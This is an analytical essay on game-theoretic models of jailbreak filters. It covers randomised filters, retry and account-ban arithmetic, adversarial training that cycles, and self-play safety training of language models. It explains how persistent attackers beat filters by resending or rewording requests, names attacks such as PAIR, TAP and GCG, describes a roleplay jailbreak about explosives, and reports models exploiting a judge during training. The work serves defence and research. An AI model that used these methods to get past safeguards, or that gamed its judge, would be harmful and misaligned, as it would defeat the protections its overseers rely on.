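A novice who copies a single recipe from a forum is close to the one-strategy attacker. An expert who can tailor a disguise to each question is closer to the attacker in Pydi and Jog's model, as is a program that tries several disguises and keeps whichever works. Perez and Sharma's definition of a universal jailbreak includes automated approaches, so some universal jailbreaks are closer to Pydi and Jog's attacker too. A single strategy in a red-teaming programme may correspond to many separate choices in the game.

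Many people together can also act like an attacker who chooses a strategy separately for each answer, even if each person knows only one strategy. If one group wants the answers strategy 1 can obtain and another wants those strategy 2 can obtain, the filter faces both strategies at once. The one-strategy model applies when the same person wants both sets of answers but can use only one strategy.

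A real filter probably faces a mixture of attackers who can use both strategies and attackers who must pick one. Suppose a share λ of attackers in the constructed example can use both. Blocking a all the time still gives a loss of 2, while blocking it half the time gives 1.5 + λ. If λ is 1/4, randomising lowers the loss to 1.75. If λ is above 1/2, blocking a every time is best, so there is a pure equilibrium again. The cut-off of 1/2 is specific to this example, but the example shows that a pure equilibrium can exist even when some attackers are limited to one strategy.

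Another problem is that harm may not be a sum over requests when an attacker needs a whole series of answers. Perez and Sharma scored the human attacks on their prototype filter by whether the answers were about as detailed as an unguarded model's, and no participant obtained more than six of the ten answers by that standard. Six answers do 60 per cent of the possible harm if each does a tenth of the damage, but they do none if the project fails without all ten.

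Under this all-or-nothing payoff, randomising can help even against an attacker who chooses every disguise separately. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers, which do 1 unit of harm only as a complete set, and can disguise all ten requests as the same harmless question. Blocking that question would cause a loss of 1 unit from false alarms, so a deterministic filter loses 1 whether it blocks the question or allows it. A filter that blocks it with probability 0.23, independently for each request, loses 0.23 from false alarms. All ten requests get through with probability 0.77¹⁰, or about 0.07, so the total loss is about 0.30. This reduction in loss disappears if the attacker can resend each blocked request until it gets through.

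## What happens when the attacker can try again and learn?

In Pydi and Jog's game, each player moves once and the filter classifies each request once. Real attackers try again after a refusal. Researchers call such attackers adaptive, but the word covers three abilities: knowing the filter, sending the same request again, and using refusals to learn where the filter's boundary lies.

The model describes only what the attacker knows, and it assumes the attacker knows nearly everything. In their version of the game, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give the attacker complete access to the classifier and unlimited queries, withholding only the outcome of any random draw. They measure the average error per attempt, and treat an attacker who needs just one success in N attempts as a separate problem.

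### Knowing the filter

In a pure equilibrium, the order of moves makes no difference. In the uniform example, where benign requests lie between 0 and 4, harmful ones lie between 3 and 7, and ε = 1/2, a filter with its boundary at 3.5 has an adversarial risk of 1/4, which is the most error an attacker who has studied it can cause. An attacker who has never seen the filter can cause the same error by shifting both kinds of request half a unit towards each other. A designer who sees those shifts before choosing a filter still cannot get the error below 1/4.

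Knowing the filter helps an attacker when the filter is not at equilibrium. The striped filter described earlier, which alternates between very narrow strips of blocking and allowing from 2.5 to 4.5, also has an error of 1/4 against the half-unit shifts. An attacker who knows where the strips are can raise the error to about 1/2, so secrecy keeps it at 1/4 only until attackers find them. Deployed filters are probably more like the striped one, since testers keep finding attacks that the designers missed.

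An attacker who learns from earlier attempts cannot push a deterministic filter's error above its adversarial risk, just as publishing the filter cannot. Resending the same text doesn't help, because the filter always gives the same verdict. A randomized filter may block a text once and let it through on a later try.

### Sending the same request again

If a request gets through with probability q on each independent attempt, it gets through at least once in n attempts with probability

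1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For q = 0.01, this is 50 per cent after 69 attempts and 99.3 per cent after 500.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and applying it to the average q of many requests can mislead. If half of all harmful requests have a 2 per cent chance on each attempt and the other half have none, the average is 1 per cent, but at most half of them can get through, however many attempts are made. Jailbreak data show this kind of variation. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), earlier work found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. If every prompt had the same q, it would fall much faster, at an exponential rate. The slower decline suggests that some prompts have a very small chance on each attempt.

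Developers have begun to report results over several attempts. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI passes a model at n attempts only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them. The testing company Gray Swan tried 1,810 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success in every scenario, those figures would imply success rates of 0.6 and 2.1 per cent per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 45 per cent of the time against Astra and 88 per cent against Sol. The true figures for 100 attempts are probably lower, because some scenarios are harder to attack than others.

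In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "Nag Factor" for the advantage an attacker gains by resending the same input. They tested randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over randomly altered copies, against a version that used the same alterations every time. On CIFAR-10 images, the fixed version's accuracy stayed level however often the attacker resubmitted an image, while the random version's accuracy fell below that level.

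Fixing the randomness made another defence, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, less accurate under attack. Under a standard attack, the random version classified 88 per cent of images correctly and the fixed version 67 per cent. But cycling through three noise patterns worked as well as using fresh noise each time, and an attacker encounters all three by submitting an image three times.

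### Retrying with one strategy

In the previous section's example, a filter gained from randomising because each attacker had to pick one strategy. Strategy 1 does 2 units of harm through region a, where blocking causes 1 unit of harm through false alarms. Strategy 2 does 1 unit of harm through region b, which the designer always leaves open. If the attacker has one attempt, the lowest possible loss is 1.5 if the filter randomises and 2 if it doesn't.

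Now suppose the attacker still commits to one strategy but can submit each request up to n times, and the filter blocks region a with probability β, drawing afresh each time. Benign users don't retry. The designer's loss is

- β + 2(1 − βⁿ) against strategy 1
- β + 1 against strategy 2.

The best β makes the two equal, which requires βⁿ = 1/2. So β = 2^(−1/n), and the loss is 1 + 2^(−1/n).

| Attempts, n | Best probability of blocking a | Designer's loss |
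|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 1.99 |

By the tenth attempt, randomising has almost no benefit. With more than one attempt, this filter is not part of an equilibrium either. An attacker who must move first and chooses between the strategies by coin toss can force a loss of only 1.5, because the designer can respond by always blocking a or always allowing it. The order of moves therefore matters even though the filter randomises.

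The pure equilibrium returns if the attacker can change strategy between attempts. The attacker can then use both strategies in two attempts, and the designer does best by always blocking *a*, for a loss of 2.

Retrying also weakens the other filter in the previous section that gained from randomising. There, an attacker needed ten answers to do any harm, and blocking each question with probability 23 per cent reduced the designer's loss from 1 to 0.30. If the attacker has two attempts at each answer, the lowest loss the designer can achieve with a fixed blocking probability is about 0.55. With five attempts, it is about 0.81.

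When the attacker can retry without limit or penalty, fresh randomness on each attempt doesn't help the filter, whatever the payoffs. Any text that the filter blocks with a probability below 1 eventually gets through. A deterministic filter that blocks exactly the texts the random filter always blocks would stop just as many harmful requests, and would refuse fewer benign users who give up after one try.

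### Randomness that lasts

A designer can make retrying pointless by keeping the same random draw for longer. Suppose a company tosses a coin once for each account, so that half of accounts face a filter that always blocks region a and half face one that never does. For an attacker with one strategy and one account, the loss returns to 1.5, however often they resend.

An attacker with n accounts gets n draws, though, and the best achievable loss rises with n just as in the table. Even with a single account, an attacker who tries strategy 1 and switches to strategy 2 after a refusal causes a loss of 2 under either filter. The arrangement is also hard on some benign users, who would always be refused an answer that other accounts get.

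The company could instead use a secret key to fix the draw for each text. Resending the same words would then fail, but changing one word would produce a new draw. Since attackers can reword a request in many ways, this would hardly slow them down.

Even a deterministic filter can face this problem if it reads the guarded model's answers, which are usually partly random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a model may refuse a request and then give a harmful answer to the same request, worded identically. Repeated sampling appeared to succeed for every request when answers were checked only for typical refusal phrases. The success rate was 50 per cent when another model judged the answers, and 42 per cent in an informal manual review. Some of the additional successes may be incoherent answers that the judge misclassified.

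A disguise that works 1 per cent of the time counts as a hundredth of an error in the one-shot game, but the designer should count it as almost a whole error against someone willing to make 500 attempts.

### Learning from verdicts

Attackers who cannot see inside a filter can still train an approximate copy of it. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a designer can efficiently learn a good classifier of some type from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a near-copy from its verdicts. The attacker's task is easier in one way, because some classifier of that type matches the verdicts perfectly, while there may be none that matches the true labels the designer was trying to learn. But the copy is accurate only on average, and could still be wrong about the rare disguised inputs that matter most to an attacker.

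Randomising between classifiers makes the attacker's copy less accurate. Suppose a system uses one classifier with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, and they disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The attacker's best copy imitates the classifier used more often, so it is wrong when the system uses the other one and the two disagree. Its error is Δ times the smaller of p and 1 − p. In experiments on the Enron emails, a collection often used to test spam filters, randomising between two classifiers made them harder to copy. The advantage shrank as the classifiers had more training data, probably because they agreed more often.

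Vorobeychik and Li then asked how a designer with two classifiers should choose p. In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts an input that always fools one classifier and fools the other with probability 1 − Δ. The designer's best choice is p = 1/2, even if one classifier is much more accurate, and the attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. If the classifiers disagree on 20 per cent of inputs (Δ = 0.2), the attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

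More accurate classifiers make this defence weaker, because they can disagree on fewer inputs. Two classifiers with error rates of 2 per cent can disagree on at most 4 per cent of inputs, so a targeted attack succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. Vorobeychik and Li see this as a trade-off between performance on current data and vulnerability to future attacks, and do not recommend using bad classifiers.

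In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tampers with a broad class of inputs and can't pick the one most likely to succeed. The designer then usually does best by always using the more accurate classifier. But if that classifier is much easier to attack, an even mixture of the two can be better because it can lead the attacker to target the other one.

This analysis assumes that the designer has only two classifiers and cannot combine their verdicts, and that the attacker has only one attempt. Under those assumptions it seems to favour an even mixture, because jailbreaks are mostly targeted. If the system picks one of the two classifiers at random for each attempt, an attacker who submits the same input n times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − Δ/2ⁿ. For Δ = 0.2, three attempts raise the attacker's chance of success from 90 to 97.5 per cent.

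Geary and Gouk compare choosing between classifiers at random with hiding a single classifier. In their experiments, people pool reports of past verdicts, with 5 per cent of the reports wrong, and update their beliefs about which classifier is in use. On a credit-card fraud dataset, a hidden decision tree at first did at least as well as a random choice between two trees. Within about 100 pooled reports, people had identified the hidden tree, and its accuracy had fallen below that of the random choice, which kept its advantage even when everyone knew the odds. Secrecy can also harm the designer from the start. Geary and Gouk cite work by Ghalme and colleagues in which concealing the classifier considerably reduced its accuracy.

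Each person in these experiments gets only one verdict. If attackers can make repeated requests, a fresh random draw for each request protects well against learning but poorly against retrying, while a secret draw that never changes is vulnerable to learning instead. A deterministic filter at equilibrium avoids both problems, though randomness in the guarded model's answers can still make retrying worthwhile.

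### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits and the other (the follower) responds. Most work on strategic classification makes the designer the leader. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the roles depend on who adapts faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can tailor their emails to it, so the designer leads. If the designer retrains it every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to anticipate the filter's reaction, so they lead.

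In a zero-sum game with a pure equilibrium, the loss is the same whichever player moves first, but in the two-strategy example the order matters. If the filter never randomises and the designer can retrain it before attackers change strategy, the loss is 1, because the designer blocks region a when attackers use strategy 1 and allows it when they use strategy 2. If attackers change strategy faster than the designer can retrain, the loss is 2. Attackers who are slower than the designer could raise the loss from 1 to 1.5 by choosing a strategy at random for each request.

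Zrnic and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and under some further conditions, play settles at the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. When the designer uses logistic regression and everyone wants a favourable score, both sides prefer the designer to follow. The two sides can't share such a preference in a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* applies the leader-follower idea within a single conversation. In each round, the defender accepts, rejects or redirects a prompt, and the attacker sees the reply before writing the next prompt. In one example, the attacker asks a language model to play a character who is an expert on explosives. The model declines but offers a safer tip, which the attacker uses to ask how the character would explain smoke. The redirection avoids an immediate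 failure but makes a later one possible. A mathematical model with a single verdict per request leaves out this effect.

The payoffs in this framework are simpler than in Pydi and Jog's game. The defender loses 1 if there is a jailbreak and nothing otherwise, so rejecting every prompt is optimal. A blocked prompt can also pass the framework's test for a local equilibrium even when a persistent attacker would probably succeed with prompts near it. It passes if the average success rate of nearby prompts is at most ε. If that rate is 5 per cent, an attacker who tries 20 nearby prompts at random has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.

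Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, study a designer who can change the classifier after every verdict. Each person sees the current classifier and, where possible, alters their data to get a favourable verdict. The designer sees only the altered data, then learns whether the verdict was right. If one of the available classifiers is perfect, the strategic Littlestone dimension equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learning method makes in the worst case.

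The number of mistakes can be much larger when people can alter their data. Suppose there are ten ways to phrase a question. Attackers use nine of them, each sticking to one, and the designer doesn't know which phrasing is safe to allow. If every benign user also sticks to one phrasing, the designer can start by blocking all ten. The first benign user the filter refuses reveals the safe phrasing, so the designer makes only one mistake. If benign users can switch to any phrasing that the filter allows, refusing one of them reveals nothing. The designer has to allow some phrasings and wait for attackers to use them, which can take nine mistakes. A developer is usually worse off than this designer, because nobody tells the developer which verdicts were wrong.

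### Measures against accounts

Developers also act against the people who send harmful requests. Anthropic may warn users who break its rules, suspend them or close their accounts. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.45 million in the previous six months. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so they do not measure jailbreaking. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans in 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000.

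A ban limits the number of attempts per account. If a developer closes an account after five refusals and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker succeeds with about 5 per cent of accounts and needs about 20 accounts on average to get an answer. The attack is then worthwhile only if an answer is worth more to the attacker than 20 accounts, so bans can deter attackers in the way described in the previous section.

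This depends on accounts being hard to replace. Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic asks some users whose activity looks suspicious for a government identity document and a live selfie. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones, according to a company statement summarised in The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*.

Benign users also accumulate refusals. At the refusal rate of 0.05 per cent in Anthropic's month-long trial, someone who sends 2,000 harmless requests can expect one refusal. If refusals were independent, closing accounts after one refusal would ban 63 per cent of such users, while closing them after five would ban 0.4 per cent. In practice, false alarms probably cluster among people such as virologists, who would reach any limit much sooner.

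Rate limits slow an attacker down without changing the eventual result. At a limit of 50 attempts a day, 500 attempts take ten days. The delay helps if the developer uses it to notice the attack and retrain the filter.

Monitoring across conversations lets a developer treat accounts differently. For users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, OpenAI refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests and gives its monitoring systems more context. In the game, flagging an account lowers the weight ratio T, because more of its requests are likely to be harmful. T was about 10 in the earlier example, where one request in 100,000 was harmful. If one request in 100 from flagged accounts is harmful and each kind of error is as bad as before, T for those accounts is about 0.01. In the uniform example, when only harmful requests can move, the best boundary then drops from 4 to 2.5. Attackers can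 respond by spreading their attempts over many accounts or by mixing them with harmless requests.

The equilibrium results require a list of permitted attacker moves that doesn't depend on the filter. This requirement fails when the attacker can learn from earlier answers, even if the filter reads an account's whole history and we treat each history as a single point in a one-shot game. The filter has to release each answer before it sees the next request, and the attacker writes that request after seeing the answer, so the histories the attacker can produce depend on the filter.

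Retraining shortens the useful life of an attack. OpenAI, for example, runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme to investigate new jailbreaks. If developers detect and fix attacks quickly, an attacker who uses a good jailbreak risks losing it. Attackers therefore have a reason to save their best jailbreaks for when they need them most, so developers may not see them or train against them.

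## Can training against an attacker reach the equilibrium?

A developer who doesn't want to wait for new jailbreaks can build an attacker and train against it. The usual method, adversarial training, repeats two steps. An attack program finds the most damaging permitted change to each training example, and the developer then adjusts the classifier to get the altered examples right. Each player in turn makes a best response to the other's latest move. If the moves stop changing, neither player can gain by switching, so the players have reached an equilibrium. But the moves may never stop changing. In matching pennies, for example, alternating best responses cycle forever.

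Training can also move away from an existing pure equilibrium. In the uniform example, with benign requests from 0 to 4, harmful ones from 3 to 7 and ε = 1/2, a filter with its boundary at 3.5 has the lowest possible adversarial risk, 1/4. If the attack program moves only the requests whose verdict it can change, like the penalised attacker of Pinot and colleagues, the developer's best response is to reverse every verdict between 3 and 4. The retrained filter makes no errors on the altered examples, but adversarial risk rises from 1/4 to 3/8. This happens even though the attack was also a best response. Many attacks are equally damaging to the original filter, and the one used here does not form an equilibrium with it.

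### A linear game in which training cycles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that adversarial training can fail to converge even for linear classifiers. Each example has a label y, either 1 or −1, and a list of numerical features. Feature i has an average of μᵢ in examples with label 1 and −μᵢ in the others, and the features are independent given the label. The attacker can change every feature by up to ε. The learner chooses a list of weights w, predicts the sign of the weighted sum w·x, and minimises

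average of max(0, 1 − y w·x) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The left-hand term, the hinge loss, is zero only when the prediction is right by a sufficient margin. The right-hand term penalises large weights.

A feature is non-robust if μᵢ is no larger than ε in size, because the attacker can move its average to zero or beyond. Suppose μᵢ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and the learner gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.02 in examples with label 1 and raises it by 0.02 in the others. Its average for label 1 is now −0.01, so the retrained classifier gives it a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original examples in the opposite directions, which makes the average for label 1 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

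Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on a non-robust feature can't stay positive or stay negative for two rounds in a row. Training can therefore converge only if these weights shrink to zero. They don't shrink to zero if there are enough non-robust features, each with an average below half of ε, and λ is large enough. The learner keeps using these features because many weak features together can be very accurate.

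The game has a pure equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives the non-robust features no weight. To reach equilibrium, the attacker has to move each non-robust feature by exactly μᵢ, so that its average is zero for both labels. The learner then has no reason to use the feature, and once the learner ignores it, the attacker gains nothing by moving it farther. Adversarial training misses this attack because it always uses the whole budget on any feature with a nonzero weight, which moves the averages past zero and makes the feature predict the label again.

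For linear classifiers there is a way round the problem. The worst attack on weights w lowers y w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The learner can put this into the loss and minimise

average of max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε Σ|wᵢ|) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

This formula accounts for how the attack changes when the weights change, whereas adversarial training treats the latest attack as fixed. Balcan and colleagues prove that minimising the formula sets the weight of every non-robust feature to zero.

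Balcan and colleagues also compared the two methods on an artificial dataset. One feature gives the correct label 70 per cent of the time, and the attacker can't reverse it. The other 2,000 features are non-robust, with the values of μᵢ and ε used above. Adversarial training produced a classifier that was right about every example when nobody attacked and wrong about every example under attack. The direct method produced one that was right 70 per cent of the time in both cases, which is the most the robust feature allows.

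In a test on a real task, telling handwritten 0s from 1s, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 64/255. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80 per cent with the direct method and about 20 per cent with adversarial training. The gap depended on how many adjustments the learner made in each round. With one small adjustment per round, the two methods did about equally well, but adversarial training lost about 10 percentage points with a second adjustment and almost 20 with a third. The theorem assumes a full best response in every round, which is the worst case here. A developer who retrains a filter thoroughly on only the latest jailbreaks is closer to that case than one who makes small changes and keeps old attacks in the training data.

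A well-known remedy for cycling is to respond to the opponent's whole history. If both players in matching pennies respond to how often the other has shown each face so far, the frequencies approach one half. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these long-run averages converge to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game, but the players' moves from round to round may not. Balcan and colleagues cite later work in which players using a related learning rule keep cycling.

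For neural networks there is no simple formula for the worst attack, so the direct method can't be used. Balcan and colleagues leave that case to future research.

### Minimising a substitute for errors

A training method that reaches an equilibrium may reach it in a slightly different game. Small changes to a classifier's weights usually leave the number of errors unchanged, so a training program can't use that number to work out how to adjust the weights. Programs instead minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. The filter gives each request a score f(x) and blocks it if the score is positive. A harmful request adds φ(f(x)) to the loss and a benign one adds φ(−f(x)), where φ is a function that falls towards zero as its input grows. A common choice is the logistic loss, φ(a) = log(1 + e^(−a)). Under attack, each request adds the highest loss it can reach by moving a distance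 of at most ε.

This new game also has a pure equilibrium. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves that the minimax and maximin values are equal for a very general class of surrogate losses, and that an optimal score function and a worst pair of altered distributions both exist. Any worst pair is an optimal attack on every optimal score function. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this may be why an attack designed for one network often works on another. They recommend algorithms that improve the classifier and the attack together, unlike adversarial training, which looks for the best attack on the current classifier at every step.

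But a score function that is nearly optimal for the surrogate loss can still make a bad filter. Suppose benign and harmful requests have the same distribution and equal weight, and the attacker can turn any request into any other. The best a filter can do is block everything or nothing, which gives an error of 1/2. Scoring every request 0 gives the lowest possible logistic loss, log 2, about 0.693. Now suppose one request scores 0.01 and all others score −0.01. The attacker can turn every benign request into the one with the positive score and every harmful request into one with a negative score, so the filter is always wrong. Yet its loss is only 0.698. As the scores get closer to zero, the loss approaches its minimum while the error stays at 1.

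In a later paper, Frank and Niles-Weed use this example, adapted from work by Meunier and colleagues, to show that minimising a surrogate can leave the true risk high. They then prove that a loss avoids the problem for every distribution exactly when

(φ(a) + φ(−a))/2 < φ(0) for some a.

No convex loss meets this condition, which rules out both the logistic loss and the hinge loss. The function 1/(1 + e^(a−τ)) meets it for any positive τ. With this loss, a strongly positive or strongly negative score has a lower average loss than a score of 0, even where benign and harmful requests are equally common. The best scores therefore stay away from zero, and a tiny change can't reverse the verdict. But such losses aren't convex, which generally makes them harder to minimise.

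Convex losses do work for many distributions. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proves that when the distributions have densities, minimising a typical convex loss also minimises adversarial risk if and only if the optimal filter is essentially unique. For the two bell curves described earlier, the optimal filter is essentially unique as long as ε is less than half the distance between their centres.

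In the uniform example with equal weights, the condition fails because every boundary from 2.5 to 4.5 is optimal. The best score throughout that range is 0, so a score that alternates between just above and just below 0 in very narrow strips has almost the same loss. But it produces the striped filter from earlier, whose adversarial risk is about 1/2 instead of 1/4.

If T is not exactly 1, the best boundary is unique, and minimising a convex loss eventually minimises the true risk too. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* calls the failures "rather atypical" for similar reasons, but notes that these results don't show how quickly the true risk falls. With T = 1.01 in the uniform example, a striped filter's logistic loss can still be within 0.00001 of the minimum, a difference that few training runs would detect.

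### Language models that train against each other

Researchers have recently trained language models adversarially by having one model attack another. Four of these systems come with a theorem about equilibrium, but only one, the game of Deng and colleagues described earlier, trains a filter. In that game, a generator rewrites examples to fool a guardrail model. Deng and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, but not that the filter at equilibrium blocks every harmful request.

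The other three systems train the answering model. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a single model called Self-RedTeam plays both attacker and defender. The attacker disguises a harmful request or makes a benign one look suspicious, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A separate classifier, WildGuard, predicts whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender scores points for harmless answers and for refusing only harmful requests. The attacker gets the opposite score, apart from adjustments for following the required format and for keeping the rewritten request as harmful or harmless as the original.

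The experiments covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of attacks from a fixed set called WildJailbreak fell from 74 to 37 per cent. For a comparable model trained only on fixed attacks, the rate fell to 51 per cent. PAIR, an attack that revises its prompts after failures, succeeded 11 per cent of the time instead of 22. Self-play also kept the attacks varied. An attacker that trained against an unchanging defender used the same tactic 86 per cent of the time, while under self-play no tactic made up more than 30 per cent.

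In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object to both the shared model and the zero-sum score. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks is unsafe to use as a defender. An attacker whose score is the opposite of the defender's can also win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models. The attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one, so gibberish doesn't help and the game isn't zero-sum. The judge compares two answers at a time instead of scoring each one.

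They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (fixed prompts) | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak (fixed prompts) | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| AdvGame's attacker, ten tries | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |

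AdvGame did best against every attack except GCG, which uses access to the model's internals to find text that is often unreadable, but Paulus and colleagues trained only against readable attacks. Some of the improvement came from refusing more requests. On harmless requests that look harmful, Qwen's compliance fell from 100 to 94 per cent and Llama 3.1-8B's fell from 99 to 70 per cent.

*MAGIC* also uses separate models, but it freezes one while it trains the other, then swaps. This resembles the alternation that cycles in Balcan and colleagues' game, though each turn has a limited number of steps. Safety-trained models often refused to write attacks, so *MAGIC* first trains the attacker on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request. The paper reports better defence than earlier methods without a loss of helpfulness.

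### "Safe at equilibrium"

The theorem behind Self-RedTeam is that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely. In the idealised game, the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for any safe answer, including a refusal. Suppose a defender at equilibrium answered some prompt unsafely. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's score at equilibrium would be at most −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so it could not have been at equilibrium.

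This proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Its conclusion can fail if the defender chooses answers partly at random, as language models usually do. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt on which the defender can score at most 0.2. On another prompt, which the attacker never sends, the defender gives an excellent answer worth 1 two thirds of the time and an unsafe answer worth −1 the rest of the time. The average score there is 1/3, so the attacker has no reason to switch prompts. The defender has no reason to improve its answers to a prompt that is never sent, so this is an equilibrium even though some of those answers are unsafe.

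*MAGIC* avoids this by requiring the defender to give a best response to every possible prompt, whether or not the attacker would send it. If some safe reply is always available, the defender then never gives an unsafe one. This conclusion is stronger, but it follows almost immediately from the requirement, because a defender that always picks the highest-scoring answer will never pick one with a negative score when another scores at least 0. The argument doesn't involve the attacker, but in practice training relies on the attacker to find the prompts on which the defender isn't yet choosing the best answer. The theorem doesn't show that the attacker will find them all.

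Training also changes the equilibrium. All three systems penalise the defender for departing from its original behaviour, which helps it remain fluent. With a penalty of strength β, the defender's best strategy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(score/β).

Any answer that the original model might give therefore keeps some probability. AdvGame uses β = 0.1. At that value, if the original model is equally likely to give a safe and an unsafe answer, and the judge scores the safe one 1 point higher, the unsafe answer's probability falls to about 1 in 22,000. If the judge scores the safe one only 0.2 points higher, the unsafe answer's probability is still 12 per cent.

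Paulus and colleagues use the same penalty to argue that AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium. They assume the defender can set its answer to each prompt separately, but changing a network's weights affects its answers to many prompts. They also treat the defender's best answer as depending on the original request and whether it was harmful, but a deployed model receives only the rewritten text. If an attacker can turn a benign request and a harmful one into the same text, the best answer depends on how often each occurs, and therefore on the attacker's strategy. The defender then can't find its best answer one prompt at a time without considering the attacker.

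### Whether the conditions hold

None of these theorems about language models shows that the training in use reaches an equilibrium, and *Chasing Moving Targets* says so in an appendix. The experiments suggest that it doesn't. By the end of training, Self-RedTeam's defender gave harmless answers to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts, but 21 to 54 per cent of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts still worked, depending on the model. An attacker at an equilibrium of the full game would have used prompts like those. At best, training had reached an equilibrium of a game restricted to the attacks that the attacker had learned to write.

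AdvGame's results fit the theory of cycling. Paulus and colleagues generate each round's training examples from running averages of the two models' recent weights. When they used the latest weights instead, the attack success rate rose from 8.5 to 49.5 per cent on WildJailbreak and from 4.7 to 19.9 per cent on HarmBench. They suggest that, without averaging, the models overfit to recent changes. Giving the attacker no training in jailbreaking raised the rates less, to 16.6 and 5.1 per cent.

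The guarantee also depends on the judge. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score answers one at a time, the rewards during training looked better, but 30.8 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks and 14.1 per cent of HarmBench attacks succeeded. They attribute this to the models exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Self-RedTeam's improvements don't seem to come mainly from such exploitation, because they also appeared in tests with other judges.

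WildGuard and the similar classifier used as the judge in *MAGIC* are safety filters, and they stay fixed during training. The theorems therefore guarantee only that a filter would label every answer safe. The attacker in training gets no reward for a harmful answer that the judge labels harmless, so training does not push it to find such answers, even though a real attacker would want them.

The last condition, that a safe reply is always available, is reasonable for a model that can refuse, but it is harder to meet when refusing a benign request counts as a failure. *Chasing Moving Targets* restricts the defender to strategies that answer benign requests, and claims that the theorem still applies unchanged. But the proof replaces the defender with one that refuses everything, which this restriction forbids. To repair the proof, the replacement would have to refuse harmful requests and answer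 benign ones, so the model would need to be able to tell them apart.
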